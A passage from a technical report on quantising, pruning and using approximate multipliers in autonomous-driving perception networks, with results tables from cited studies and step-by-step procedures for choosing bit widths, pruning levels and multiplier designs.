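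These tests cover cameras and lidar separately. A network that fuses the two could have the same problem as PETR wherever it adds or joins their features, because the ranges may not match. Engineers can check for a mismatch before conversion by recording the range of each input at the point of fusion. If the ranges differ greatly, separate scales or an extra normalisation layer before fusion may prevent the accuracy loss.

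### Floating-point formats with 8 and 4 bits

Integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. The usual 8-bit floating-point format for inference (FP8) has eight equal steps between one power of two and the next, so its step size is 0.125 between 1 and 2 but 8 between 64 and 128.

FP8 suits a layer such as the one in the occupancy network, where most values were below 6 and a few were very large. It would help PETR less. If PETR adds a feature of 3 to an embedding of 100, FP8 rounds the sum to 104, as it would for a feature of 4 or 5. The feature would keep its detail only where the embedding is small.

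The common 4-bit floating-point format (FP4) can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Chips therefore use a separate scale for each small block of values, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its own block. Chips such as Thor run faster in FP4, which makes the format attractive for vehicles.

The driving results above all use integers, so they do not show how much accuracy a network would lose with FP4 or FP8. Qwen3-32B lost little accuracy with 4-bit floating-point weights, but it is a language model. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) includes FP8, but its data come from a warehouse. It also measures speed on different data-centre processors, the A100 for 8-bit integers and H100-class chips for FP8, so the format is not the only reason for any difference in speed. A team that plans to use FP4 on the road should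 treat it as an experiment and keep an 8-bit version ready.

### A procedure

The PointPillars tests by Fuengfusin and colleagues can serve as a worked example because they include the accuracy and speed of each option. The mAP is for moderate-difficulty objects in KITTI, and the times are for a Jetson Orin.

| Version | mAP | Share kept | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 64.64 | 100% | 32.9 ms |
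| 16-bit throughout | 64.58 | 99.9% | 18.3 ms |
| 8-bit, PTQ | 13.12 | 20.3% | 14.8 ms |
| 8-bit, QAT | 58.24 | 90.1% | 14.8 ms |
| One layer in 16 bits, PTQ | 61.36 | 94.9% | 14.3 ms |
| Three layers in 16 bits, PTQ | 63.84 | 98.8% | 18.4 ms |
| Three layers in 16 bits, QAT | 64.47 | 99.7% | 18.4 ms |

#### Start at 8 bits

The team should first convert the network to 8 bits with PTQ, using a separate weight scale for each channel and choosing the activation range by search. This needs only a few hundred unlabelled frames and little computation. For CenterPoint, Wang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one processor, and the more elaborate LiDAR-PTQ took two to four hours. The team should also build a 16-bit version, which takes almost no extra work and is a fairer baseline for measuring the 8-bit speed-up. Many papers report speed-ups over 32 bits, although 16 bits alone made PointPillars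 1.8 times faster.

If the 8-bit version meets every limit on the real chip, including those for individual classes and distances, the team doesn't need to try another format. The 8-bit version of PointPillars fell far short, with its pedestrian score dropping from 50.55 to 1.71.

#### Rank the layers

The next step is to find which layers cause the loss. Fuengfusin and colleagues quantised one layer at a time, left the rest at 32 bits and measured mAP. PointPillars has 23 layers, so this took 23 evaluations, which they repeated with five random seeds. For a network with 100 layers and a ten-minute evaluation, one round would take about 17 hours. The method needs labelled validation data but no training.

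Testing whole modules first, as Zhang and colleagues did with BEVFormer, is quicker. Another shortcut is to compare the network's outputs before and after quantising a layer, which needs no labels. *Q-PETR* uses the signal-to-noise ratio:

SQNR = 10 · log₁₀ (mean squared output / mean squared error)

A ratio of 20 decibels means the typical error is a tenth of the typical output. The ratio may not reflect errors that are small on average but affect important objects, so the team should also check the layers with the worst ratios by testing accuracy.

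The ranking of layers by sensitivity also depends on the task. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) found that, in networks that reconstruct 3D scenes, the most sensitive blocks and channels differed between estimates of depth, camera position and 3D points. If a perception network outputs both objects and lanes, the team should rank the network's layers separately for each output and keep at higher precision those that matter to either.

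#### Keep the worst layers in 16 bits

The three most sensitive layers in PointPillars were the first layer (which encodes the raw lidar points), the layer that outputs the boxes, and an early backbone layer. Fuengfusin and colleagues added the layers in order of sensitivity, which took three trials, whereas testing every set of three layers would have taken 1,771.

Moving only the first layer from 8 to 16 bits raised mAP from 13.12 to 61.36 and added no time, because that layer ran no faster in 8 bits. Moving all three layers raised mAP to 63.84 but increased the time per frame by almost a quarter compared with the 8-bit version. Fuengfusin and colleagues attribute the delay to converting numbers between formats. The team should therefore time each combination on its own chip, since the total time can't be predicted from the speed of individual layers.

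#### Retrain if necessary

If the network still exceeds the budget, the next option is QAT, but it takes far more computation, so a better PTQ method is worth trying first. For CenterPoint with pillars, Zhou and colleagues needed 94 processor-hours for QAT and about three for LiDAR-PTQ, with nearly identical scores. Large networks may also need the staged training that worked for BEVFormer-Base.

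If two kinds of values share a quantization scale, as in PETR, quantization-aware training may still leave a large accuracy loss, and the team may have to redesign part of the network. Whether the team retrains or redesigns the network, it has to repeat its safety tests on the new version.

#### Stop if the budget cannot be met

The team should decide in advance how many attempts to make, because repeated tuning against the same validation data will eventually produce a version that passes by luck. If no attempt meets the budget, the remaining options are to run the network in 16 bits, choose a smaller network or buy a faster chip.

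Only two faster versions of PointPillars meet a 99% limit, one with 16 bits throughout and one using QAT with three layers in 16 bits. The QAT version loses 1.4% of its score for cyclists, so it would fail if each class had its own 99% limit. On the Orin it is also slightly slower than the 16-bit version, which needed no retraining. Using 16 bits throughout is therefore the best choice for this network on this chip.

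## Choosing how much to prune

Quantisation offers only a few bit widths, but a team can prune any share of a network's weights and has to decide where to stop. Image classifiers can often lose most of their weights and remain just as accurate on ordinary test images, but for many of the same networks, any pruning lowers accuracy on noisy or blurred images.

### The prune-and-retrain loop

Most pruning follows a loop, which Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, use in this form:

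1. Train the full network to completion.
2. Give every weight or filter an importance score and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights while holding the removed ones at zero.
4. Test the network, then either stop or go back to step 2.

Each cycle removes the same share of the remaining weights. At 20% per cycle, three cycles leave 51% of the original weights and ten leave 11%. The loop takes a lot of computation because Liebenwein and colleagues repeat the full original training schedule after every cut. For their smaller ResNets, that schedule is 182 passes through the data, so ten cycles plus the original training would take about 2,000 passes.

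The simplest importance score is the size of the weight. A better one multiplies the weight by its typical activation. For a whole filter, engineers often add up the absolute values of its weights. Taylor importance instead estimates how much the training loss L would change if the weight w were zero:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

If a weight is 0.03 and the slope of the loss there is 2, its score is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. A weight of 0.82 with a slope of only 0.01 scores about 0.008, so pruning would remove it first even though it is 27 times larger. The estimate treats each weight separately and is accurate only for small changes, which is one reason to prune in several steps. It also depends on the images used to compute it, so if none of them include fog, weights that matter only in fog will score low.

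### From fewer weights to shorter running times

Structured pruning speeds up networks on ordinary chips, but these chips usually cannot skip the scattered zeros that unstructured pruning leaves. Some chips, including NVIDIA's graphics processors since 2020, support a compromise in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero. The chip stores the two remaining values with a 2-bit index for each, so four 8-bit weights take 20 bits instead of 32, and it skips the other two multiplications. This can double the peak speed of matrix multiplication. But the sparsity is fixed at 50%, so pruning removes two large weights from a group of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, yet leaves two weights in a group of four tiny ones. Buyers should check whether a chip's advertised speed assumes this pattern, since a network without it will not reach that speed.

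Even structured pruning saves less time than the number of removed operations suggests. *MDP* (Sun, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2025) cut the ResNet-50 image classifier from 4.1 to 0.5 billion operations, a factor of eight, but the network ran only 5.2 times faster. The method first times each layer on the target chip with different numbers of input and output channels, then solves for the network with the highest total importance within a time limit. Most of the cuts fell in the early layers, which process the largest feature maps and so take the most time.

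The rest of the system limits the gain further. If the pruned part takes a share p of the running time and becomes k times faster, the whole network speeds up by

S = 1 / (1 − p + p / k)

Pruning a part of the model that takes half of the running time can at most double the overall speed. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) gives an example from ORION, a driving model built around a language model. Removing a quarter of its decoder layers made the decoder 1.33 times faster with little extra trajectory error. The decoder takes about half of the time per frame, so the projected speedup for the whole model was about 1.13 times.

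### Prune potential

Liebenwein and colleagues linked pruning to driving safety by testing whether a sparsity that looks harmless on ordinary test images is also harmless on other images. Their measure, prune potential, is the highest sparsity at which the pruned and retrained network's error stays within 0.5 percentage points of the original network's error on the same data. They calculated it separately for ordinary images and for each type of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, frost and contrast changes, at the middle of five severity levels.

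The study tested nine networks with two methods of pruning weights and two of pruning filters. The table gives results for six of them, using the simpler method of each kind. DeepLabV3, which is related to the network in MLPerf Automotive, labels every pixel of images from the Pascal VOC dataset.

| Network and dataset | Weights, ordinary | Weights, average corruption | Weights, worst corruption | Filters, ordinary | Filters, average corruption | Filters, worst corruption |
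|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 55.3% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 66.3% | 0% |
| WRN-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.7% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | 53.1% | 33.5% | 0% |
| DeepLabV3, Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

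The average prune potential looks tolerable for most of the classifiers, but in five of the six networks at least one corruption left no room for pruning. The exception was WRN-16-8, an unusually wide network. In ResNet-20, random noise too weak to trouble a human viewer was enough to reduce the prune potential to zero.

A second measure is how much more the pruned network's error rises than the original's when the images change. For example, if corruption raises the original's error from 9% to 25% and the pruned network's from 9% to 28%, pruning has added 3 points of error that doesn't appear on ordinary images. In ResNet-20, this extra error reached about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning, and it tended to grow with sparsity.

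Similarity to the original network does little to protect a pruned network's accuracy. On noisy images, pruned networks gave the same answers as their originals more often than separately trained networks did, but they still lost more accuracy than the originals.

#### What the results say about dataset size

Filter pruning removed 65 to 86% of the weights in the three CIFAR-10 networks above but only 13.7% in ResNet-18 on the much larger ImageNet. Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, because ResNet-101, also trained on ImageNet, could lose 53%. Architecture alone can therefore change the figure about fourfold. The pruning method matters too, since a more careful way of choosing filters raised ResNet-18's figure to 30.4%. With weight pruning, the same share of weights could be removed from ResNet-18 on ImageNet as from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

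DeepLabV3 had the lowest prune potential, although its training set, Pascal VOC, has only about 10,000 images. Its backbone had first trained on ImageNet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size either, but it suggests that task difficulty can matter more than the amount of data. Repeating the scaling check described earlier, with pruning in place of quantisation, would isolate that effect. The results do show that a sparsity found on CIFAR-10 doesn't indicate how much a driving network can be pruned.

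#### The four guidelines

Liebenwein and colleagues draw four guidelines from these results:

- Do not prune if the data may change in unexpected ways once the network is in use.
- Prune moderately if training and pruning can take account of some of the changes.
- Prune fully only if they can take account of all of them.
- Add altered images to the retraining data to raise the prune potential.

The second guideline is the practical one for driving. Public roads always bring unexpected changes, so the first guideline, taken literally, would rule out pruning in cars, which goes further than the evidence supports. The experiments compare each pruned network with its own original, without accounting for delay. A carmaker may find the original too slow and have to choose between a pruned network and a smaller one.

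The fourth has good support, at least for weight pruning. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with eight corruptions mixed into the training and retraining images, then tested on others. For ResNet-20, the average prune potential on the unseen corruptions was 84.7%, and the worst was 72.6%, compared with zero in the original experiments. However, the unseen corruptions resembled the ones in training, which included snow and one kind of random noise, while the test included fog, frost and another kind of noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses for changes unlike those in training.

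Filter pruning, the kind that speeds up networks on ordinary chips, benefited less reliably. ResNet-56's average potential rose from 64.8 to 77.1%, but ResNet-20's fell from 55.3 to 34.4%, and VGG-16's worst-case potential stayed at zero. One possible reason is that the unpruned networks had also become more accurate on corrupted images, so the pruned ones had a higher accuracy to match.

### Whether pruning can make a network more robust

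Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable result in *A Winning Hand*. They pruned five image classifiers by 50 to 95% with six methods, training each combination five times, and measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The two traditional methods lowered robustness, especially at high sparsity. One prunes once after training and then fine-tunes, and the other prunes gradually during training. Two "rewinding" methods moderately improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness. After each round of pruning, they reset the learning rate to its early, higher value and retrain in full. One of them also resets the surviving weights to their early values. Robustness improved most with two methods that never train the weights, and instead search a randomly initialised network for weights whose removal improves accuracy. These methods sometimes slightly lowered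 ordinary accuracy.

Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute the earlier negative findings to unsuitable methods or to networks with too little spare capacity. Method cannot be the whole explanation, because Liebenwein and colleagues keep the trained weights and restart the full learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning, which is very close to one of the rewinding methods that did well.

Network size explains some of the difference. The search methods did better at high sparsity in larger networks, and WRN-16-8, the widest network in the other study, lost little of its prune potential. The scoring probably explains another part. Diffenderfer and colleagues use the average accuracy over 15 corruptions, while the zeros in the table above come from the worst one. If pruning raises accuracy by 1 point on 14 corruptions and lowers it by 5 points on the last, the average rises by 0.6 points,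 but the prune potential for the last corruption is zero. Rewinding also gives the pruned network many times the normal amount of training, which could improve it regardless of the pruning.

For a car, performance in the worst condition matters more than the average. All six of Diffenderfer and colleagues' methods remove individual weights, so their networks would need specialised hardware to achieve the savings. Teams that prune filters or channels instead should therefore expect some loss of robustness until their own tests show otherwise.

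### Pruned driving networks

Sun and colleagues pruned StreamPETR, one of the camera detectors that lost so much accuracy at 8 bits, and then fine-tuned it. They timed every version on nuScenes with the same desktop graphics card, an RTX 3090.

| Pruning ratio | mAP | Share of mAP kept | NDS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.449 | 100% | 0.546 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.451 | 100.4% | 0.551 | 1.18 |
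| 50% | 0.441 | 98.2% | 0.544 | 1.23 |
| 60% | 0.427 | 95.1% | 0.532 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 0.394 | 87.8% | 0.512 | 1.36 |

Only the 45% version would keep 99% of the original mAP, and it runs 18% faster. Going from 60 to 70% lowers mAP by another 3.3 points and adds very little speed. The pruning ratio here seems to be a target for cutting running time rather than a share of weights. All four speed-ups fit the formula above if the pruned part takes 34 to 38% of the running time. Removing that part entirely would then make the detector only about 1.6 times faster.

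#### A driving model with ten billion parameters

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then plans a path. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed parts of the model without retraining it. The trajectory errors below are in metres, cover 6.4 seconds and are for the best of six predictions. The driving scores come from a simulator in which the model steers, and higher scores are better.

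| Parameters removed | Time per plan | Error, ordinary clips | Error, unusual clips | Driving score, ordinary scenes | Driving score, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,342 ms | 0.842 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.510 |
| 24% | 1,032 ms | 0.950 | 1.119 | 0.828 | 0.595 |
| 30% | – | 1.237 | 1.416 | 0.866 | 0.651 |
| 39.4% | 978 ms | 0.951 | 1.118 | 0.793 | 0.600 |

Total sparsity is a poor guide to how much accuracy a pruned model loses. The 39.4% version predicts paths better than the 30% version because of where the cuts were made. The 24% and 30% versions lost parts of the vision and language component. The 39.4% version has the same cuts as the 24% version and also lost nearly 94% of one type of channel in the component that plans the path. Those channels contributed almost nothing. When Kim and colleagues removed the same number of channels at random, the error rose to 3.47 metres.

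The importance score made a similar difference. With 24% pruned, the trajectory error on ordinary clips ranged from 0.95 to 2.98 metres depending on the method. Scoring parts only by their effect on the planned path gave an error of 1.01 metres but damaged the model's understanding of the scene. Its score on a test of questions about driving scenes fell from 73.2 to 37.0, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Kim and colleagues ranked each part twice, once by its importance for explanations and once by its importance for paths, and used the higher rank. This kept the question score at 68.8. A team could rank filters the same way for day, night and fog and remove only those that rank low in all three, though this would need testing.

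The driving scores are harder to interpret, because they rose as path prediction got worse. A car can drive well without following the path one human took, so the two measures need not agree. At-fault collisions occurred in only 1 to 4% of runs for the versions in the table, too few to compare the versions reliably. A team that looked only at the simulator scores would choose the 30% version, although its score on the scene questions had fallen to 47.4.

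#### Removing whole modules

In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) removed entire modules from UniAD, which combines perception, prediction and planning. They tested it on RTX 4090 graphics processors, in a simulator that accounted for the delay of each decision. Removing the module that predicts which space will be occupied increased UniAD's speed from 2.31 to 2.59 frames a second, cut its energy use per frame by 12%, and raised its driving score from 30.7 to 35.9. When something was in the way, that module had been triggering a collision check that took over 150 milliseconds.

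Also removing the module that predicts other road users' movements cut the score to 17.2. Removing only the module that labels the road and its boundaries raised the score slightly, to 32.2, but the car collided more often, and 55% of the collisions were with fixed structures. An average driving score, like average accuracy, can therefore hide a specific new danger. The speed gains were also small, with UniAD reaching only 3.6 frames a second even without all three modules.

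None of these tests covers lidar networks, and the camera results may not apply to them. Many lidar networks compute only at occupied grid cells, so they spend part of their time finding and moving data, and removing channels may not reduce that time. A team should time one pruned layer on its own chip before doing a full round of retraining.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

A team that needs a faster network can train a smaller one instead of pruning a large one. The fair comparison is between a pruned network and a smaller one that run equally fast on the same chip. Sun and colleagues made this comparison for image classification on a V100 GPU, using a large transformer called DeiT-Base and smaller DeiT models. Speeds are relative to DeiT-Base, which scored 83.36%.

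| Network | Speed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, trained as designed | 2.44 | 81.20% |
| DeiT-Base, pruned | 2.73 | 82.65% |
| DeiT-Tiny, trained as designed | 5.18 | 74.50% |
| DeiT-Base, pruned | 5.57 | 78.21% |

The pruned networks are both faster and more accurate, and the advantage grows with the size of the cut. However, they also had more training, because they started from the fully trained DeiT-Base and were then fine-tuned. A useful control would be to train the pruned network's layout from random weights for the same total time. If it did equally well, the benefit of pruning would come from finding a good layout, and the team could train that layout directly next time.

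The evidence from driving is weaker. In *Before Parc Fermé*, Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026) pruned language models that adjust the controller of a one-tenth-scale racing car. They measured in simulation how much the models improved on the default controller, and timed the models on the car's Jetson AGX Orin. The original 3-billion-parameter model produced 45 tokens a second. A pruned version produced 58, but its improvement over the default controller was 7.6 points smaller than the original model's. An unpruned model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 73, with an improvement 21.7 points smaller.

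Benfenati and colleagues conclude that pruning gives the better trade-off, but the small model was faster than the pruned one and used a third less memory. Linear interpolation between the two unpruned models gives a loss of about 10 points at 58 tokens a second, so the advantage of pruning at equal speed is probably modest. Pruning in stages while the model was still learning from driving feedback worked better than pruning the finished model, even when the finished model got extra training to recover.

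They also found that a smaller model can take longer to respond. The racing car uses two models in sequence, and pruning the second by 20% doubled its response time from 4.1 to 8.2 seconds because the pruned model wrote longer answers. Driving models that write explanations face the same problem, but perception networks mostly avoid it because their outputs have a fixed size.

Pruning is the better first choice when a good large network already exists and the team has the resources to retrain it. A smaller design is more promising if the network must run several times faster and most of its running time is spent in parts that pruning cannot shrink. The smaller network needs the same tests on fog, noise and darkness, since it may be no more robust than the pruned one.

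### When to stop

After each pruning cycle, the team should divide the accuracy loss in each required condition by the loss allowed there, and stop pruning when any ratio exceeds 1. The conditions and limits come from the hazard analysis described earlier.

In this invented example, each cycle removes 20% of the remaining weights, and the figures are the percentage points of recall lost.

| Sparsity | Clear day (limit 1.0) | Night (limit 0.5) | Fog (limit 0.5) | Average | Largest ratio |
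|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 36% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 49% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 59% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 3.6 |

A limit of 0.5 points on the average loss would allow 49% sparsity, but the loss in fog would then be almost twice its limit. The team should return to the 36% version and can try a smaller cut from there. If even the first cut fails, the network has no prune potential for that condition. The team can then add similar images to the retraining data and try again, or leave the network unpruned.

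When a team tests many conditions, the worst result will sometimes be due to chance. Before rejecting a pruned version, the team should repeat the failed test on more images and, if possible, on a second network pruned from a different random start. It should also keep at least one condition out of training, scoring and retraining, as Liebenwein and colleagues recommend, to get some idea of how the network performs under changes nobody planned for.

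Pruning should stop earlier if the network already meets its deadline on the real chip. If the team also plans to quantise the network, it should test a quantised copy after every pruning cycle, since the accuracy-loss budget has to cover both pruning and quantisation.

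## Deciding whether to use approximate multipliers

A team can change a network's weights or bit widths after the chip is made, but approximate multipliers are part of the chip. The accelerator's designer therefore has to decide whether to use them, often before anyone knows which networks the chip will run. The designer needs to know how the errors add up in a network and whether exact multipliers with fewer bits would save more energy.

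### How the circuits save energy

A digital multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, then adds these one-bit partial products in columns. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 partial products. The addition takes the most complex circuitry, so most approximate designs simplify that step.

Truncation leaves out the rightmost columns of partial products, which contribute least to the result. *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining* (Meng, Burleson and De Micheli, 2025) tests a 7-bit design that drops six columns, or 21 of the 49 partial products, and uses 43% less power than the exact circuit. The error never exceeds 321, about 2% of the largest possible product, but the circuit can return 0 for small products such as 7 × 7. A milder variant keeps the columns but ignores the carries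 between them.

Other designs shorten the two numbers before multiplying. DRUM keeps a few bits starting from the first 1 in each number, while SSM can cut only at fixed places. Wu and colleagues found that DRUM lost less accuracy than SSM when both kept few bits.

Mitchell's logarithmic multiplier represents each number as 2ᵏ(1 + f) and uses k + f as its approximate logarithm. For 3 × 3, each input is 2¹ × 1.5, so both approximate logarithms are 1.5, their sum is 3 and the result is 2³ = 8.

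Engineers can also let a search program design the circuit. Mrazek, Sekanina and Vasicek (2020), in *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators*, started from exact multipliers, changed a few gates at random and kept the best version, repeating this a million times per run. Their library contains 29,911 approximate 8-bit multipliers. The search can also favour accuracy on the numbers that a network uses most. *Automated Circuit Approximation Method Driven by Data Distribution* (2019) describes multipliers that are always exact when one input is zero, because many weights are zero. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *HEAM*, weighted each possible error by how often the pair of inputs causing it occurred in a small digit-reading network. With the same circuit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 88.47% to 88.39%. A circuit fitted to common values may be least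 accurate on unusual ones, so a vehicle designer should include night and fog images when counting the inputs.

### Simulating a multiplier in a network

An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 input pairs, so a designer can calculate every output in advance and store it in a table. The simulated network then looks up each product instead of multiplying. A similar table for 16-bit inputs would need 4.3 billion entries, so designers usually have to simulate the circuit's behaviour for wider multipliers, which is slower.

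Table lookups are slower than ordinary multiplication. *FAME* (Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues, 2026) reports slowdowns of 5 to 10 times on an old desktop processor and 2 to 3 times on a small graphics processor. Building the multipliers on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, avoided the slowdown. Each new multiplier took about 25 minutes to prepare, but ResNet-18 then took 130 milliseconds per image, the same as with exact multipliers.

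Adding random errors to exact products is faster still. This method took 31 milliseconds per batch of images in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues, 2025), compared with 301 for a detailed simulation and 4,567 on their FPGA. But a real circuit makes the same error every time it multiplies the same two numbers, which random errors do not reproduce. The method can narrow the choice of multipliers, but the designer should then test the remaining candidates with their actual tables.

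### How errors add up in a layer

Software usually runs a convolutional layer as a matrix multiplication. An n × m matrix holds the inputs and an m × p matrix holds the weights, where n is the number of image positions, m the number of weights in each filter and p the number of filters. Each of the np outputs is a sum of m products.

Suppose each product has an error with mean μ, the multiplier's bias, and standard deviation σ, its spread. If the errors are uncorrelated, their sum has mean mμ and variance mσ². The expected square of any random quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so the expected squared error of one output is mσ² + m²μ². Over all outputs, it is

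expected squared error = np(mσ² + m²μ²)

The spread term grows in proportion to m and the bias term in proportion to m². They are equal when m = (σ/μ)², and the bias term is larger only when m exceeds this value.

For the 2-bit multiplier that returns 7 for 3 × 3, whether bias or spread contributes more error depends on the layer. Its bias is −0.125 and its variance is 0.234, so (σ/μ)² is 15. MobileNets contain layers whose 3 × 3 filters each cover one channel, so m is 9. The spread term is then 9 × 0.234 = 2.1 and the bias term is 81 × 0.0156 = 1.3, so spread contributes more. In an ordinary 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels, m is 576. The spread term is then 135 and the bias term is 5,184, so bias accounts for nearly all of the error.

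### Does bias really dominate?

Alahakoon and colleagues derived this formula and concluded that bias dominates in networks of realistic size. They tested this by adding random errors to every product in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet images. The bias ranged from 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the spread from 0 to 2 × 10⁻³. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, fell from the high 80s to below 10%. ResNet-50, the deepest of the three, failed at smaller errors than the others.

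They predicted each network's total distortion by summing the formula's result over its layers. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between predicted distortion and accuracy was −0.862, where −1 would mean that every increase in distortion came with lower accuracy. This is useful for ranking multipliers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of bias in particular. Accuracy falls when either bias or spread increases, so many formulas that rise with both would give a strong negative correlation.

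Even in these tests, bias often contributed less to the error than spread did. In a layer with 576 products per output, the largest bias tested outweighs spread only if the spread is below 0.00072, about a third of its maximum.

#### The hardware results

Alahakoon and colleagues also tested a version of Mitchell's multiplier on an FPGA, changing the size of its built-in correction. The table gives five of their twelve settings, with (σ/μ)² calculated from their figures.

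| Setting | Bias μ (× 10⁻⁵) | Spread σ (× 10⁻³) | (σ/μ)² | Predicted distortion (× 10⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 (no correction) | −1.850 | 26.2 | 2.0 million | 280.7 | 72.4% |
| 0100 | −0.627 | 20.6 | 10.8 million | 173.5 | 74.8% |
| 0110 | −0.021 | 18.4 | 7.7 billion | 138.4 | 75.8% |
| 1000 | 0.604 | 16.8 | 7.7 million | 115.4 | 76.3% |
| 1010 (standard) | 1.200 | 16.1 | 1.8 million | 106.0 | 77.5% |

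Bias cannot explain these results. Even at the most favourable of the twelve settings, it would outweigh spread only in a layer with more than 1.5 million products per output. The largest layer among the paper's examples has 1,152 products per output, and the largest filters in ResNet-50 have 4,608 weights. From the first row to the last, predicted distortion falls by a factor of 2.65, exactly as much as σ² does. Between settings 0110 and 1010, the size of the bias grows 57-fold, yet accuracy rises from 75.8% to 77.5%.

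The correction may still have worked by removing a systematic error. Mitchell's method makes every product too small in magnitude. If the random test inputs included negative numbers, as the tiny averages suggest, the errors on positive and negative products had opposite signs and cancelled in the mean. The consistent underestimate would then appear as spread in the errors. A designer should therefore measure both μ and the average error relative to the size of the product.

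The hardware tests also differ greatly from the simulated ones. The spread of the multiplier's errors was 8 to 13 times the largest spread simulated, yet accuracy stayed above 72%. Real errors probably get smaller as the product does, while the injected ones did not. It is also unclear whether the chip ran MobileNet, as stated in the text, or ResNet-50, as listed in the table.

In deep networks, the formula also ignores how errors grow and cancel between layers, as described earlier, because it adds up the errors as if every layer received exact inputs. The predicted distortion therefore always rises with the number of layers, even in a network that corrects most of its errors.

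#### Better evidence that bias matters

A comparison of two nearly identical circuits gives stronger support for reducing bias. *Low Error-Rate Approximate Multiplier Design for DNNs with Hardware-Driven Co-Optimization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes 8-bit multipliers built from two kinds of 3-bit block. The first block has a bias of −1.125 because all its errors are underestimates. The second is wrong for the same six input pairs, but its errors go in both directions and partly cancel.

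The average absolute error of the full 8-bit multiplier fell only from 137 in the first design to 115 in the second. But on CIFAR-10, VGG-16's accuracy was 29.59% with the first design and 91.60% with the second, compared with 93.51% for exact multiplication. The second design saved less power, 13% instead of 21%. Testing only on handwritten digits would not have revealed most of the difference in accuracy, since both designs scored about 99%.

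### ResNets from 8 to 50 layers

Mrazek and colleagues tested their evolved multipliers in eight ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10. They used one multiplier for all convolutional layers, without retraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent and multiplier power as a share of the exact 8-bit circuit's power.

| Network | Exact, 100% power | 71% power | 65% power | 50% power | 36% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
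| ResNet-8 | 82.85 | 81.02 | 68.94 | 62.13 | 19.30 |
| ResNet-14 | 85.81 | 85.48 | 82.86 | 82.71 | 16.47 |
| ResNet-20 | 88.09 | 88.00 | 86.39 | 84.94 | 22.52 |
| ResNet-26 | 89.70 | 89.76 | 89.48 | 83.03 | 20.80 |
| ResNet-32 | 88.22 | 88.24 | 88.21 | 86.44 | 26.01 |
| ResNet-38 | 89.67 | 89.28 | 88.71 | 86.86 | 26.02 |
| ResNet-44 | 88.13 | 87.71 | 86.26 | 82.54 | 11.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.35 | 88.39 | 88.21 | 84.04 | 15.56 |

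Mrazek and colleagues conclude that, at half the multiplier power, using a network more complex than ResNet-32 makes no sense. They report its accuracy as 86.86%, but their table lists that figure for ResNet-38 and 86.44% for ResNet-32. Either way, the two deepest networks were less accurate than both ResNet-32 and ResNet-38 and needed more multiplications.

Accuracy loss did not change steadily with depth. At half power, ResNet-8 lost 21 points, ResNet-32 lost 2 and ResNet-50 lost 5. The versions with exact multipliers do not improve steadily with depth either, so differences in training may account for some of the variation. A designer could not have predicted the best depth from the ImageNet tests above, in which the deepest network was the most fragile.

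The sharp drop at low power is more worrying for a vehicle. ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 86 to 26% when power went from 50 to 36% of the original. A multiplier chosen close to such a drop could leave little margin for a new network or unusual images.

These tests also suggest that the direction of the errors matters. Cutting the last bit from both inputs, which always underestimates the product, gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 64.32% at 75% of the power. With the evolved circuit at 50% of the power, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 84.04%, even though the circuit's average absolute error was slightly larger.

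### Object detection on the road

Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection*, tested approximate arithmetic in YOLOv3, a camera detector with 106 layers. They first reduced its numbers from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, then used approximate adders and multipliers for each number's significant digits, keeping the sign and exponent exact. The multiplier used the 2-bit blocks described above for three of its four quarters and exact circuits for the most significant quarter.

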